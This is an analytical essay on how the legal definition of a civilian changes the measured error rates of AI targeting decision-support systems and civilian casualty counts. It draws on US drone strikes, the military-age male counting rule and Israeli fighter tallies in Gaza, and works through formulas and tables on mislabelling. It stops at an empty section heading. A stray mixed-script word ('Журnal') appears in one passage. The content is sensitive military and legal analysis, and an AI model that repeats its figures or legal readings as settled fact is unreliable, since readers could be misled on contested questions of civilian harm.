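# How the definition of civilian harm shapes the evaluation of AI targeting systems

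## What AI targeting tools do and how their errors are measured

An AI decision-support system is software that helps military staff decide what to attack. It sorts surveillance data, proposes or ranks targets, or estimates what a strike would do, and a person then decides. An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human input once somebody has activated it. The same equipment can work as either. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) gives the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode an operator orders the engagement, and in auto-fire mode the system engages the selected target itself.

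*Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, describes decision-support systems as fully integrated into current armed conflicts, mostly in planning, targeting and assessing attacks. Both makers and critics of these systems cite error rates. But people use "error rate" for at least four different quantities, some of which cannot be calculated until someone decides which casualties were civilians.

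### From surveillance data to a strike

AI targeting tools use whatever data an army can collect. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals.

One job of AI targeting tools is object detection, in which software trained on labelled pictures marks a shape in an image as a truck, a bridge or a person. Devitt (2022) points out that developers have far fewer pictures of military objects to train on than of dogs and cats. Even a correct detection can contribute to a wrong target list, because a building's outline does not show what the building is used for. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, an essay critical of military AI, attributes the American bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, to an outdated data set. The site had once belonged to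 a military facility but was a school by 2016 at the latest.

Linking a person to an armed group is harder. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the process into two steps. People first decide which class of persons they may lawfully attack, such as members of a certain group. Then a person or a machine sorts individuals into or out of that class. Soldiers in a uniformed army may be recognizable by sight, but members of armed groups often wear no uniform, so analysts use what Wolf calls proxy features, which tend to go together with membership but do not make anyone a lawful target. Examples in press reports about Israel's practice include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

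One such feature is weak evidence, but Wolf argues that many can add up, and he illustrates this with invented numbers. In his example, a person with all ten features on a list has a 90% probability of belonging to the group. With nine, the probability may be 80% or 75%, depending on which feature is missing, and a single contrary feature, such as being a woman, may lower it to 0.1%. The software turns the combination of features into a score, and the staff choose a cut-off above which a person becomes a proposed target.

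The next step is ranking, which saves time. Blanchard and Bruun note that ordering targets by priority also influences which ones users see and concentrate on.

After a person is put on a target list, he still has to be located. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports of an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?", which uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen target is at a given place. This step can fail even when every earlier step was right, because the phone may be in the house without its owner. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war was a failure of this type, since the planners had mistaken the embassy for a different building. The ICRC warns that an error in one system can cascade through a chain of decisions. If one tool is right about membership nine times in ten, and a second tool is independently right about location nine times in ten,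 only 81 strikes in 100 will be aimed at a real member of the group who is where the software placed him.

In some states, software already helps to estimate how many civilians an attack will kill incidentally, according to the ICRC. The commander needs this estimate because the law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, though no treaty defines "excessive" as a number.

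At the end of the chain, a person approves or rejects the software's output. According to Wolf, this reviewer can either look at some of the data the software used and judge whether the result seems plausible, or check something the software has not used. Press accounts of Lavender, an Israeli tool for rating residents of Gaza, describe a minimal version of the second check, in which an operator confirmed only that the proposed target was male. A false output kills nobody until a human accepts it and acts on it, so a good reviewer can make up for a poor tool. The ICRC worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, which is worst under stress.

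### Who is a civilian, and what happens in case of doubt

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces of a party to the conflict and is not part of a spontaneous popular rising against an invader. Under the same article, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The protocol mainly concerns wars between states. The treaties on wars between a state and an armed group use the word "civilian" without defining it.

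The most detailed attempt to fill the gap is the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which followed five meetings with 40 to 50 legal experts each. On the ICRC's reading, an armed group consists only of people with a "continuous combat function", meaning their lasting role is to prepare, carry out or command hostilities. Everyone else around the group remains a civilian, including recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists, as well as people who buy, smuggle or make weapons outside specific military operations.

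Civilians may not be attacked "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The ICRC breaks direct participation into three tests, and an act must pass all of them:

- It is likely to harm the military operations or capacity of a party to the conflict, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- It causes that harm directly, either by itself or as an integral part of a coordinated military operation.
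- Its specific purpose is to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

Loading bombs onto an aeroplane for a particular raid passes all three tests for direct participation in hostilities, but driving bombs from the factory to a storage site for unspecified later use does not. A civilian whose act passes all three tests is still a civilian, but loses protection from attack until the act is over. Melzer (2009), the ICRC lawyer who wrote the guidance, adds in its notes that commanders need not count such a person when they weigh the expected harm to civilians near a target. A person can therefore be both a civilian and a lawful target, which matters for the calculations below.

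There is dispute over how far membership of an armed group makes a person targetable. The ICRC presents its guidance as its own view, not as binding law, and acknowledges that treaties, state practice and court decisions have not clearly settled whether members of armed groups stop being civilians. The ICRC argues that if members were merely civilians who never stop participating in the fighting, some parties to wars would have forces made up entirely of civilians. If members regained protection between attacks, they would have an advantage over soldiers, whom the enemy may attack at any time. And in its view, if family ties or loose affiliation were enough for membership, error and abuse would result.

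According to Melzer, Israel's High Court held in 2006 that independent Palestinian armed groups under occupation consist of civilians, but that a member who commits a chain of hostile acts with short rests in between loses immunity from attack for the whole chain. Some armed forces use broader categories and declare certain members of a group hostile. Soldiers may then attack those members after positively identifying them.

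All of these approaches give the same answer for a man firing a rocket, but they may differ on the group's bookkeeper. If a tool flags him and the army's category includes everyone on the group's payroll, the tool was right. Under the ICRC's interpretation, it was wrong unless he also fights. The software and data are the same in both cases, which differ only in the label, the answer recorded as correct.

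It is difficult to say how much doubt is needed to trigger the presumption of civilian status. The ICRC asks for the certainty that is reasonably achievable given the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do, rather than the certainty of a criminal trial. For some years, the United States denied that the presumption was part of customary law. Its 2015 Law of War Manual argued that a presumption could encourage defenders to neglect their duty to keep fighters and civilians apart. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the first in a series of posts from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, reports that leading experts had called the American position a "clear error" and that the Department of Defense changed it on 11 July 2023. A later post in the series quotes the new text, under which commanders must presume that people are protected from attack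 "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives.

Neither formula contains a probability, but a tool that scores people cannot work without one. Staff who attack everyone scoring 90% or more have decided that a one-in-ten chance of being wrong does not count as doubt.

*Collateral kids* (Provost and Wijenayake, 2024) describes how the presumption of civilian status works just before a strike. In its example, a phone places the leader of an armed group in an isolated house, and infrared images show seven other people inside. Nobody knows who they are, though some are probably bodyguards. Without conclusive evidence to the contrary, the commander has to treat all seven as civilians when weighing the attack. The presumption binds people who plan attacks, but not those who count the dead afterwards.

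### Four quantities called an error rate

The four quantities have different numerators and different denominators:

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Misidentification rate | people or objects marked as targets that were not lawful targets ÷ all people or objects marked as targets |
| Missed targets | lawful targets that the tool did not mark ÷ all lawful targets |
| Harm per strike | civilian deaths ÷ strikes, or strikes that harmed at least one civilian ÷ strikes |
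| Civilian share of deaths | civilians killed ÷ all people killed |

The first two measures describe how well a tool distinguishes fighters from everyone else. In an invented region of one million people, 20,000 are fighters. A tool marks 15,000 people as fighters, and 12,000 of them are. The misidentification rate is 3,000 out of 15,000, or 20%. The tool has missed 8,000 of the 20,000 fighters, or 40%.

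A third figure, the false positive rate, is the share of all civilians who are wrongly marked. Here it looks much better, at about 0.3%, or 3,000 of the region's 980,000 civilians. It is a valid measure, but it stays tiny whenever civilians vastly outnumber fighters, and it is easily confused with the share of marked people who are civilians. Wolf defines his "rate of false positives" as the rate at which people outside the class of targets end up in it, which puts all civilians in the denominator. But his worked examples, such as two wrong out of ten people classified as targets, divide by the number of people classified as targets. A reported error rate of 1% could therefore mean 1% of all civilians or 1% of the people marked as targets.

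Reducing missed targets also tends to increase misidentification, and vice versa. In another of Wolf's examples, the staff accept only people who show every feature on the list. Of those marked, 99 in 100 are real targets, but half of all real targets do not show every feature and are missed. If the staff require only 90% of the features, they identify more fighters but also mark more civilians. A single accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off used.

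The error rate also depends on the stage at which it is measured. Suppose a tool proposes 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and reviewers catch half of the mistakes without rejecting any real target. Ten of the remaining 90 names are wrong, so the error rate is 20% for the tool alone and about 11% for the tool and its reviewers together.

Harm per strike and the civilian share of deaths measure what happened to people. Both depend on the choice of weapon, the hour of the attack, the number of bystanders a commander was willing to accept, and luck. A targeting tool can influence all of these except luck, but neither figure isolates the tool's contribution.

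### One strike worked through

In a hypothetical strike, an AI tool marks a man as a fighter, reviewers approve the target, and a missile hits the house he is in. It kills him, a woman, a child and two other men whom nobody has identified. The intended target was a fighter and the woman and child were civilians, and no one disputes this. The number of civilian deaths depends on whether the two unidentified men are counted as civilians.

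| Quantity | Both men civilians | One civilian, one fighter | Both men fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification rate | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Missed targets, inside the house | 0 of 1 (0%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Strikes that harmed any civilian | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Civilian share of deaths | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

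Two rows do not depend on whether the men were civilians or fighters. The tool was right about the one person it marked, and the strike certainly harmed a civilian. The other three rows can't be filled in until someone decides how to classify the men. Under the presumption of civilian status, the civilian share is 80%. It falls to 40% under the military-age male rule, which counts men and older boys killed in a strike as fighters unless evidence shows otherwise.

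The missed-target row moves in the opposite direction. If the two men were fighters, the tool had failed to mark two of the three fighters in the house, so the label that makes the strike look cleaner makes the tool look worse. (A real missed-target rate would need a count of every fighter in the area, which hardly anybody has.)

The table also shows that one strike can have a misidentification rate of 0% and a civilian share of 80%, because the misidentification rate excludes the deaths of bystanders, meaning civilians who were not the target. A manufacturer could accurately quote the first figure and a human rights group the second.

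The results also depend on the assumption about the intended target. If he was the bookkeeper and the person counting follows the ICRC, the misidentification rate rises from 0% to 100%, and the civilian share rises by 20 percentage points whoever the other two were.

A two-way label of civilian or fighter also cannot fully describe a civilian who is taking part in the fighting. Suppose both unknown men were civilians, and one was directing mortar fire by radio when the missile struck. He was a civilian by status, but his conduct made him a lawful target. Four of the five dead were civilians, but only three were protected from attack at that moment. The share of the dead is therefore 80% if we count civilians and 60% if we count protected people. A data set with a single column for civilian or fighter does not show which of the two its compilers counted.

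### How a strike becomes a statistic

Between the house and a published percentage, people make five kinds of decision.

Nearly everyone who records casualties has to deal with the question of whether the dead were civilians. Every Casualty's *Victim status*, a guide to the legal definition for casualty recorders, reports that 37 of 40 organisations surveyed either collected information on whether victims were considered civilian or decided the question themselves.

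The table above counts only deaths as harm, so a civilian who lost a leg would not appear in any of its figures. The legal rule on excessive harm also covers injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects.

Casualty recorders set a standard of proof, which might be a name and two independent sources for each death. If a woman, a child and two men are killed, and only the deaths of the woman and the child meet that standard, the record contains two civilian deaths. The total would be the same if the men had been classified as fighters, so a reader who sees only the total cannot tell whether they were left out for that reason or for lack of evidence.

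They collect cases. A strike on a remote house with no surviving witnesses may never enter the data at all.

Finally, they divide the number of civilian deaths by the number of strikes. Suppose the same army carried out ten strikes that month, and only this one harmed civilians. The rate is 0.4 civilian deaths per strike if the two men are recorded as civilians, and 0.2 if they are recorded as fighters. Either way, one strike in ten harmed a civilian. If two missiles hit the house, killing the same five people, and the army logs each missile as a separate strike, the total becomes eleven strikes and the rate of 0.4 falls to 0.36.

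## Counting military-age men as fighters

In May 2012 the New York Times reported that the method American officials used to tally drone strike deaths "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants". Officials recorded a man as a civilian only if "explicit intelligence" proved his innocence after his death. This military-age male rule halved the civilian share in the hypothetical strike above.

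Some officials disliked the method. The Intercept, in an article attacking press coverage of drones, quotes one who had told the Times that it amounted to "guilt by association" and led to "deceptive" estimates. "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are," the official complained. The rule might also explain a claim that had puzzled outsiders. In June 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year. (Even the CIA's own records contradict him. According to Reprieve, a campaign group, leaked documents show that the agency had recorded at least one civilian casualty that April.)

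### What is documented and what is disputed

The evidence for the rule comes from anonymous officials, who did not all describe it the same way. The White House would not comment on the record for ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths*, but one official described a narrower rule. If a group of fighting-age men were in a home where "we know they are constructing explosives or plotting an attack", the government assumed that all of them were involved. This version requires some evidence about the house, whereas the Times's version requires only that the men were in a strike zone. *Sex and Drone Strikes*, a paper critical of the practice, reports that a presidential aide called the Times's account a "wild oversimplification", but that officials did not deny presuming that unknown dead men were militants.

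ProPublica could not establish whether the rule was new, or whether it covered all covert strikes or only the CIA's. Woods (2012) attributed the rule to Obama in an article for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that kept its own count of drone deaths. The Bureau then published a correction saying that Obama had adopted a policy that began under George W. Bush.

Leaked records are consistent with the Times account but don't prove it. NBC News revealed classified assessments of who had died in 114 strikes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Refining Obama Administration's Drone Strike Narrative*, the documents describe a quarter of the dead only as "other militants" and acknowledge a single civilian casualty. The Council's writer found that plausible only if analysts counted the way the Times had described. But analysts who honestly mistook civilians for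 militants would have produced the same records.

The first official denial came in a footnote to the White House's May 2013 *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force in Counterterrorism*, which stated that "males of military age may be non-combatants" and that not all of those near a target "are deemed to be combatants". *Sex and Drone Strikes* points out that the statement could refer to choosing targets, counting the dead, or both, and that it applied only outside "areas of active hostilities".

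The same footnote reappears in the *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), a release of casualty figures by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Since that document is about counting, it settles part of the ambiguity. ODNI also wrote that its non-combatant figure includes deaths where there was "an insufficient basis for assessing that the deceased is a combatant". As written, this reverses the rule in the Times, but its effect depends on what analysts accept as a sufficient basis. If being in a bomb-maker's house is enough, the 2016 statement is compatible with the narrower 2012 rule.

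There is good evidence that officials presumed some unidentified men to be fighters because of who they were with. It remains disputed whether officials ever presumed this from age and sex alone, which agencies made such presumptions, and for how long.

### How age and sex came to stand in for status

American forces used the category "military-age male" long before the drone controversy. Shoker's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, traces it through the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, partly through interviews with people who had served there. The term, which is not a category in international law, alludes to the military draft and covers males aged 16 and over.

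In Shoker's account, the category of military-age men is used to identify fighters, as uniforms are in a conventional war. Insurgents do not wear uniforms, and American officers described them as "low-contrast" against the civilian population. Soldiers and drone crews needed something else they could see from a distance, and they could see sex and approximate age. Unlike a uniform, which is evidence of the role its wearer has taken on, sex is a physical trait that does not show what a man does.

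Officially, analysts used the category to mark men as a risk and decide whom to watch, not to classify them as fighters, which would have been plainly illegal. One of Shoker's interviewees insisted that the label "didn't imply they were combatants".

The shift from watching men to counting them as fighters is clearest in "signature strikes", attacks on people whose behaviour fits a suspicious pattern but whose names the attacker does not know. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* repeats an account of how Obama learned about them, in which the CIA's deputy director told him that the agency could see "a lot of military-age males down there" without necessarily knowing who they were. If analysts did not know a man's name before the strike, they were unlikely to learn it from the air afterwards, so they could judge him only by his sex, apparent age and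 companions.

Shoker reports that age is almost impossible to judge on a drone screen, and interviewees told her that strikes had killed boys under 16.

Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, said that the agency normally did not fire if there were women and children in the shot. If crews hold fire when they see women, most of the dead will be men whether or not the men are fighters, so a mostly male death toll cannot show that the targeting was accurate.

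Most of the identified dead are men. *'Military Age Males' in US Drone Strikes*, by AOAV, a charity that studies armed violence, draws on a Bureau project that had named 732 people killed in Pakistan. Of those who could be classified, 607 were men, 3 were women and 101 were children. AOAV concludes that men were about 99.6% of the dead, but that figure leaves out the children. Including them lowers the share to 85%.

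Shoker's interviews and official quotations show why the shortcut seemed reasonable to the people who used it, but we need the counts to know how many civilians it wrongly classified as fighters.

### The official count and the independent ones

ODNI reported that between 20 January 2009 and 31 December 2015 the United States carried out 473 strikes on terrorist targets outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, killing 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. By these figures, civilians made up between 2.4% (fewest civilians, most combatants) and 4.7% (most civilians, fewest combatants) of deaths.

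Independent groups, working mostly from press reports, arrived at higher numbers. The Bureau recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths over the same years, according to its response, *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016), archived by Airwars. Long War Journal's *US government releases data on 'counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities'* (2016) gave 207 for Pakistan and Yemen alone. Zenko's *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data* (2016) averaged three trackers' figures and got 474, but over a longer period.

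| Count | Coverage | Strikes | Civilians killed | All killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | 2009–2015, countries not named | 473 | 64–116 | 2,436–2,697 |
| Bureau, in Airwars | 2009–2015, Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia, Libya | not given | 380–801 | at least 2,753 |
| Long War Journal | 2009–2015, Pakistan and Yemen | 471 | 207 | not given |
| Zenko | Bush and Obama years, to July 2016 | 578 | 474 | 4,663 |

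These counts cover different sets of strikes. The Long War Journal found almost as many strikes in two countries as the government did in what were probably four, so at least one of them missed some strikes or divided them up differently. (The Журnal's figures for the two countries add up to 469, not 471.) ODNI published no dates or places, so nobody outside the government can match the lists. The Long War Journal thought the official estimate was low but not impossible.

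Savage, in *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, points to two notorious attacks that provide a partial check on the official count. A missile strike in Yemen in December 2009 apparently killed 41 Bedouin civilians, and a drone strike in Pakistan in March 2011 killed between 26 and 48 people, most of them apparently villagers discussing a mining dispute. Those two strikes would account for nearly all of the official minimum of 64 civilian deaths, leaving almost none for the other 471 strikes.

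In March 2019, President Trump ended the government's yearly report on civilian deaths, as Talev (2019) reported in *Trump Cancels U.S. Report on Civilian Deaths in Drone Strikes*.

### Four reasons for the gap

The two sides might mean different things by "civilian". ODNI excludes from its non-combatants anyone taking a direct part in hostilities and anyone the United States may target in "national self-defense", so it was counting people protected from attack, a narrower group than civilians. Savage suspected that the military had left out the adult Bedouins in Yemen because they had been selling food to militants camped next door. When he asked, the Pentagon answered that people who only provide services to an armed group count as non-combatants in assessments after a strike, even if they were inside the target and knew the risk. Savage concluded that his theory appeared to be wrong.

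An analyst can also use the right definition and misjudge the person. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016), a study from the American research organisation CNA, describes this as the most important problem. In Afghanistan, where the military investigated many incidents, misidentification caused most of those in which its forces harmed civilians. Troops mistook farmers digging ditches for men planting bombs, or farm tools for weapons. They also judged people to be hostile because of who they were with. In Uruzgan in 2010, a drone crew wrongly judged two vehicles to be carrying Taliban, and then judged a third to be hostile because it had joined them. A helicopter attacked all three, killing or injuring dozens of civilians.

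An error like this carries over into the count, because anyone who mistook the victims for fighters before the strike will report dead fighters after it. This can happen without any rule about men of military age. In July 2008, American aircraft bombed a group of people in Deh Bala, in eastern Afghanistan. A spokesman said the military did not believe it had harmed "anyone except for the combatants". The dead were civilians walking to a wedding, and the United States acknowledged them only after local people had found and identified the bodies.

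Other deaths are never counted. After air strikes in Farah province in May 2009, American troops inspected the places near their own position but not the village compounds, which they thought too dangerous to visit. Senior commanders blamed the Taliban for the reported deaths. An American investigation later confirmed dozens of civilian casualties. In Pakistan the United States had far fewer people on the ground than in Afghanistan, and Lewis and Vavrichek think it probably relied mainly on aerial surveillance.

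The independent figures may be too high. ODNI argues that militants plant false stories in local media, and that it has intelligence about the dead that outsiders lack. Lewis and Vavrichek accept that press reports sometimes inflate the toll of prominent incidents, so they use the lowest figure from each source.

Their study of Pakistan from 2004 to 2013 also contains the clearest demonstration of what one labelling decision can do. The New America Foundation, an American think tank, sorted the dead into civilians, militants and "unknown". It had at least 258 civilians and 198 unknowns. Lewis and Vavrichek extend the legal presumption of civilian status to the count and move all the unknowns into the civilian column:

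| Pakistan, 2004–2013 | Unknowns left out | Unknowns counted as civilians | Bureau's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 258 | 456 | 416 |
| Strikes that killed a civilian | 32 of 370 (9%) | 75 of 370 (20%) | 75 of 383 (20%) |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The chance that a strike killed a civilian more than doubles, even though there is no new information about anyone. After the change, the think tank's figures closely match the Bureau's, which suggests the two had mostly disagreed about labels, not events. The Pakistani government estimated that at least 400 civilians had been killed, along with another 200 probable civilians, according to a UN investigator.

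The published totals do not support the inference, made by both Shoker and AOAV, that the Bureau and the US government found much the same bodies and labelled them differently. Airwars calls their minimum totals for all deaths "strikingly similar", at 2,753 for the Bureau and 2,436 for the government. The Bureau's total is higher by 317 and its minimum for civilians is higher by 316, which leaves 2,373 other deaths in the Bureau's count and 2,372 in the government's. American analysts could have labelled everyone they knew of correctly and missed 316 dead civilians. Or they could have recorded hundreds of civilians as fighters and missed a similar number of real fighters. The near-perfect match is probably a coincidence, but we cannot determine from the published totals which of these happened.

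### How far a labelling rule moves the result

The effect of wrong labels is easy to calculate once we separate the two kinds of error. Let *c* be the true civilian share of deaths. Let *m* be the fraction of dead civilians whom the counters record as fighters, and *f* the fraction of dead fighters whom they record as civilians. The recorded civilians are the civilians who kept their correct label plus the fighters who got the wrong one:

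measured share = *c*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *c*)*f*

Suppose 100 people die and 60 of them are civilians, 25 of whom are men of military age. The military-age male rule counts those 25 as fighters. Then *m* is 25/60, or about 42%, and *f* is zero, because every fighter in this example is a man and is still counted as a fighter. The measured civilian share is 60% × 35/60 = 35%.

Anyone who knows *m* and *f* can run the calculation backwards:

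*c* = (measured share − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

Here that gives 35% divided by 35/60, which is 60% again. The trouble is that under the rule nobody knows *m*. It equals the share of men among the dead civilians, which is exactly the information the rule removes from the record. The answer is very sensitive to the guess:

| Assumed *m*, with a measured share of 35% and *f* = 0 | Implied true civilian share |
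|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 33% | 52% |
| 42% | 60% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 65% | 100% |

Any guess above 65% must be wrong, because it would imply that civilians made up more than 100% of the dead. In general, when *m* and *f* add up to less than 1, the assumed error rates are possible only if the measured share lies between *f* and 1 − *m*.

The inverse breaks down when *m* and *f* add up to 1. If counters mislabel 70% of civilians and 30% of fighters, the measured civilian share is 30% regardless of who died, and no calculation can recover the true share from it. Close to that point, the formula still works but is too sensitive to error to be useful. If *m* + *f* is 0.9, an error of one percentage point in the measured share becomes an error of ten points in the estimated true share.

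The formula also assumes that everyone who died is in the record, which is doubtful for the drone strikes. The minimum figures give a civilian share of 2.6% in the official count and 13.8% in the Bureau's. If the Bureau were right and mislabelling were the whole explanation, *m* would have to be about 81%, so American analysts would have recorded about four in five dead civilians as fighters. The military-age male rule could hardly account for that alone, since it does not apply to women or young children. For Pakistan between 2004 and 2014, Shoker cites Bureau figures of 416 to 957 dead civilians, of whom 168 to 202 were under 18. Adults of both sexes were therefore 60% to 79% of the civilian dead. This is only a rough check, because the years and countries differ and some of the boys would have been 16 or 17. Still, it suggests that missed deaths, or women and children recorded wrongly,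 explain part of the gap.

Wrong labels affect trends too. If *m* and *f* stay the same, the measured change between two periods is the true change multiplied by (1 − *m* − *f*), so in the example above a real fall of 20 points would be measured as about 12. If the labelling rule changes between the periods, the measured share can change even when the true share does not. Lewis and Vavrichek cite a July 2012 case in which CNN used the New America Foundation's data to report a civilian death rate "at or close to zero". With the unknowns counted as civilians, the rate was higher than in the previous two years. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, estimated that stricter rules for approving strikes saved 12 civilian lives a month in Pakistan. They used the Bureau's data, and could not have tested this with American figures that came from an unknown and possibly changing rule.

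The military-age male rule distorts the evaluation of an AI decision-support system more than it distorts the overall civilian share. Suppose a tool marks 100 men as fighters, strikes kill them all, and 20 were civilians who had nothing to do with the fighting. The tool's true misidentification rate is 20%. If the army labels the dead by the rule and no intelligence later clears anyone, all 100 are recorded as fighters and the measured rate is zero, as it would be for a tool that picked men at random. Among male targets *m* is 100%, so the inverse fails and the records contain no information about the tool's errors.

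### The case for the rule

Defenders of the rule point to real difficulties. Fighters wear no uniform, few of them are women, and investigators often cannot reach the site, but an analyst still has to record a classification.

Few fighters are women, which is a good reason to record an unidentified woman as a civilian but much weaker evidence that an unidentified man is a fighter. Suppose that in the invented region from the previous section, which has a million people, all 20,000 fighters are among the 250,000 men of military age. One of these men picked at random has an 8% chance of being a fighter, which is four times the figure for the whole population but still leaves a 92% chance that he is a civilian.

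The company a man keeps is better evidence that he is a fighter than his sex is. The official who spoke to ProPublica said of men found with plotters in remote places that "they know you, they trust you". This must often be right. According to Airwars, Associated Press reporters visited the sites of ten strikes in Pakistan and found that the strikes had killed 138 militants and 56 civilians. Counting everyone killed at those sites as a militant would have been right 71% of the time, and more often for the men alone if any of the civilians were women or children.

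But people have other reasons for being near militants. In August 2012 three fighters came to a Yemeni village to confront Salem Ahmed bin Ali Jaber, a cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda. He and his cousin, a policeman, went out to talk to them, and missiles killed all five. Unnamed Yemeni officials then said all the dead were al-Qaeda fighters. Another strike, in Pakistan, killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The Americans had not known they were in the house. The problem extends beyond drones and that period. The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) reports the official's admission that an American attack on a supposed drug boat may have killed victims of human trafficking.

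Counting every unidentified man as a civilian overstates the civilian share when some of those men were fighters. In the earlier example of 100 dead, with 60 civilians and 40 fighters, if intelligence positively identifies only 10 of the fighters, the other 30 are recorded as civilians. Then *m* is zero, *f* is 75%, and the measured civilian share is 90%. This rule mislabels 30 people, while the military-age male rule mislabels 25. The military-age male rule makes fewer mistakes when more than half of the unidentified men were fighters, and that will vary from one campaign to the next.

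So the military-age male rule can be the better guess in some wars, which its critics rarely concede. But all of its errors make the army doing the counting look better, and the same assumption can be made before the strike. *Sex and Drone Strikes* notes that American policy from 2013 required "near-certainty" that an attack would harm no non-combatants. That standard is easy to meet if the men around the target are assumed to be fighters, and the count afterwards will then seem to confirm that the crew met it. The paper also objects on principle to stripping people of protection because of a trait they cannot change, even if most men in an area really are militants.

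Neither default is necessary, because unknowns can be counted separately, as in the New America Foundation's third column. In the example, that would give 35 civilians, 10 fighters and 55 unknown, so the civilian share is somewhere between 35% and 90%. This range is unsatisfying, but it lets readers see how much is guesswork. To narrow it, investigators would have to visit a random sample of strike sites and work out *m* and *f* from what they found. The Associated Press and the Bureau went where they could get access, so their results may not hold for other strikes. In Afghanistan, American forces began checking on the ground when they could, and reclassified people they had wrongly recorded as enemies. For Pakistan, Lewis and Vavrichek suggested working with outside organisations that already had people there.

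## One war counted under several definitions of a fighter

The American drone counts covered different sets of strikes, so nobody could tell how much of the gap between them came from labels. The war in Gaza allows a cleaner comparison. It began on 7 October 2023 with an attack on Israel by Hamas and other armed groups, and there are several counts of the fighters Israel killed in Gaza between then and May 2025. Almost everyone compares these counts with the same total, the Gaza Health Ministry's death toll. The ministry is part of the Hamas-run government and does not record who was a fighter.

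Analysts therefore work out the civilian share by subtraction:

civilian share = 1 − (fighters killed ÷ all people killed)

In this formula, anyone among the dead who is not classed as a fighter counts as a civilian, including men about whom nothing is known. The toll was 52,928 on 14 May 2025, according to *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 14 May 2025* (2025) from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office. At that toll, relabelling 1,000 people moves the civilian share by about two percentage points.

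### Commanders' reports and a list of names

Early in the war, the Israeli army's figures for militants killed came largely from officers in the field. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call and the Guardian, quotes a security official who said the army had relied on "commanders saying 'I killed five terrorists'". By late 2024 the Southern Command, which is responsible for Gaza, estimated that about 17,000 militants had died, but it had no list of their names.

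Public claims about the number of fighters killed rose and fell. The army gave the government a figure of 7,860 in December 2023. Its spokesman announced 13,000 in February 2024, and a week later the army said 12,000. It claimed 17,000 in August 2024 and 14,000 "with high probability" in October. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said 20,000 in January 2025, and the Begin-Sadat Center, an Israeli think tank, later cited military sources for a figure of 23,000.

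At least one of these movements has a simple explanation, although +972 Magazine treats them as having no apparent logic. *Assessing the Gaza Death Toll After Eighteen Months of War*, Epstein's policy note for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, reports that in October 2024 the army still believed it had killed more than 17,000 militants. It was highly confident about 14,000 of them and less confident about the other 3,000.

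The reporters describe gross mislabelling. A battalion in Rafah killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded all of them as terrorists, though one of its officers testified that all but two were unarmed. Of 200 "terrorists" an army division was supposed to have killed, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz could verify only 10 as Hamas members. Neither case gives an error rate for the whole war, because an unarmed man may still belong to an armed group, and failing to verify that someone was a member does not prove that he wasn't. If the 5% that Haaretz verified applied to all 17,000, only 850 would have been fighters, about a tenth of the number of dead members whom Israeli intelligence identified by name.

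The Military Intelligence Directorate separately counts deaths among people it has identified. Its database lists 47,653 people whom it considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. According to the reporters' sources, the names come from documents the army captured from the groups. In May 2025 the directorate listed 7,330 people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in all. A source familiar with the database said that each death listed as certain was linked to a specific piece of intelligence.

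The two methods classify an unidentified dead man differently. If a commander thinks he was fighting, the commander counts him as a fighter. The intelligence analysts cannot match him to their list, so the subtraction counts him as a civilian. Suppose an AI tool had marked 17,000 men, strikes had killed them all, commanders had reported every one as a terrorist, and 8,900 were on the intelligence list. The tool's misidentification rate would be zero if the army scored it against the commanders' reports, and 48% if the army scored it against the list.

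### Women, children and the elderly as the only sure civilians

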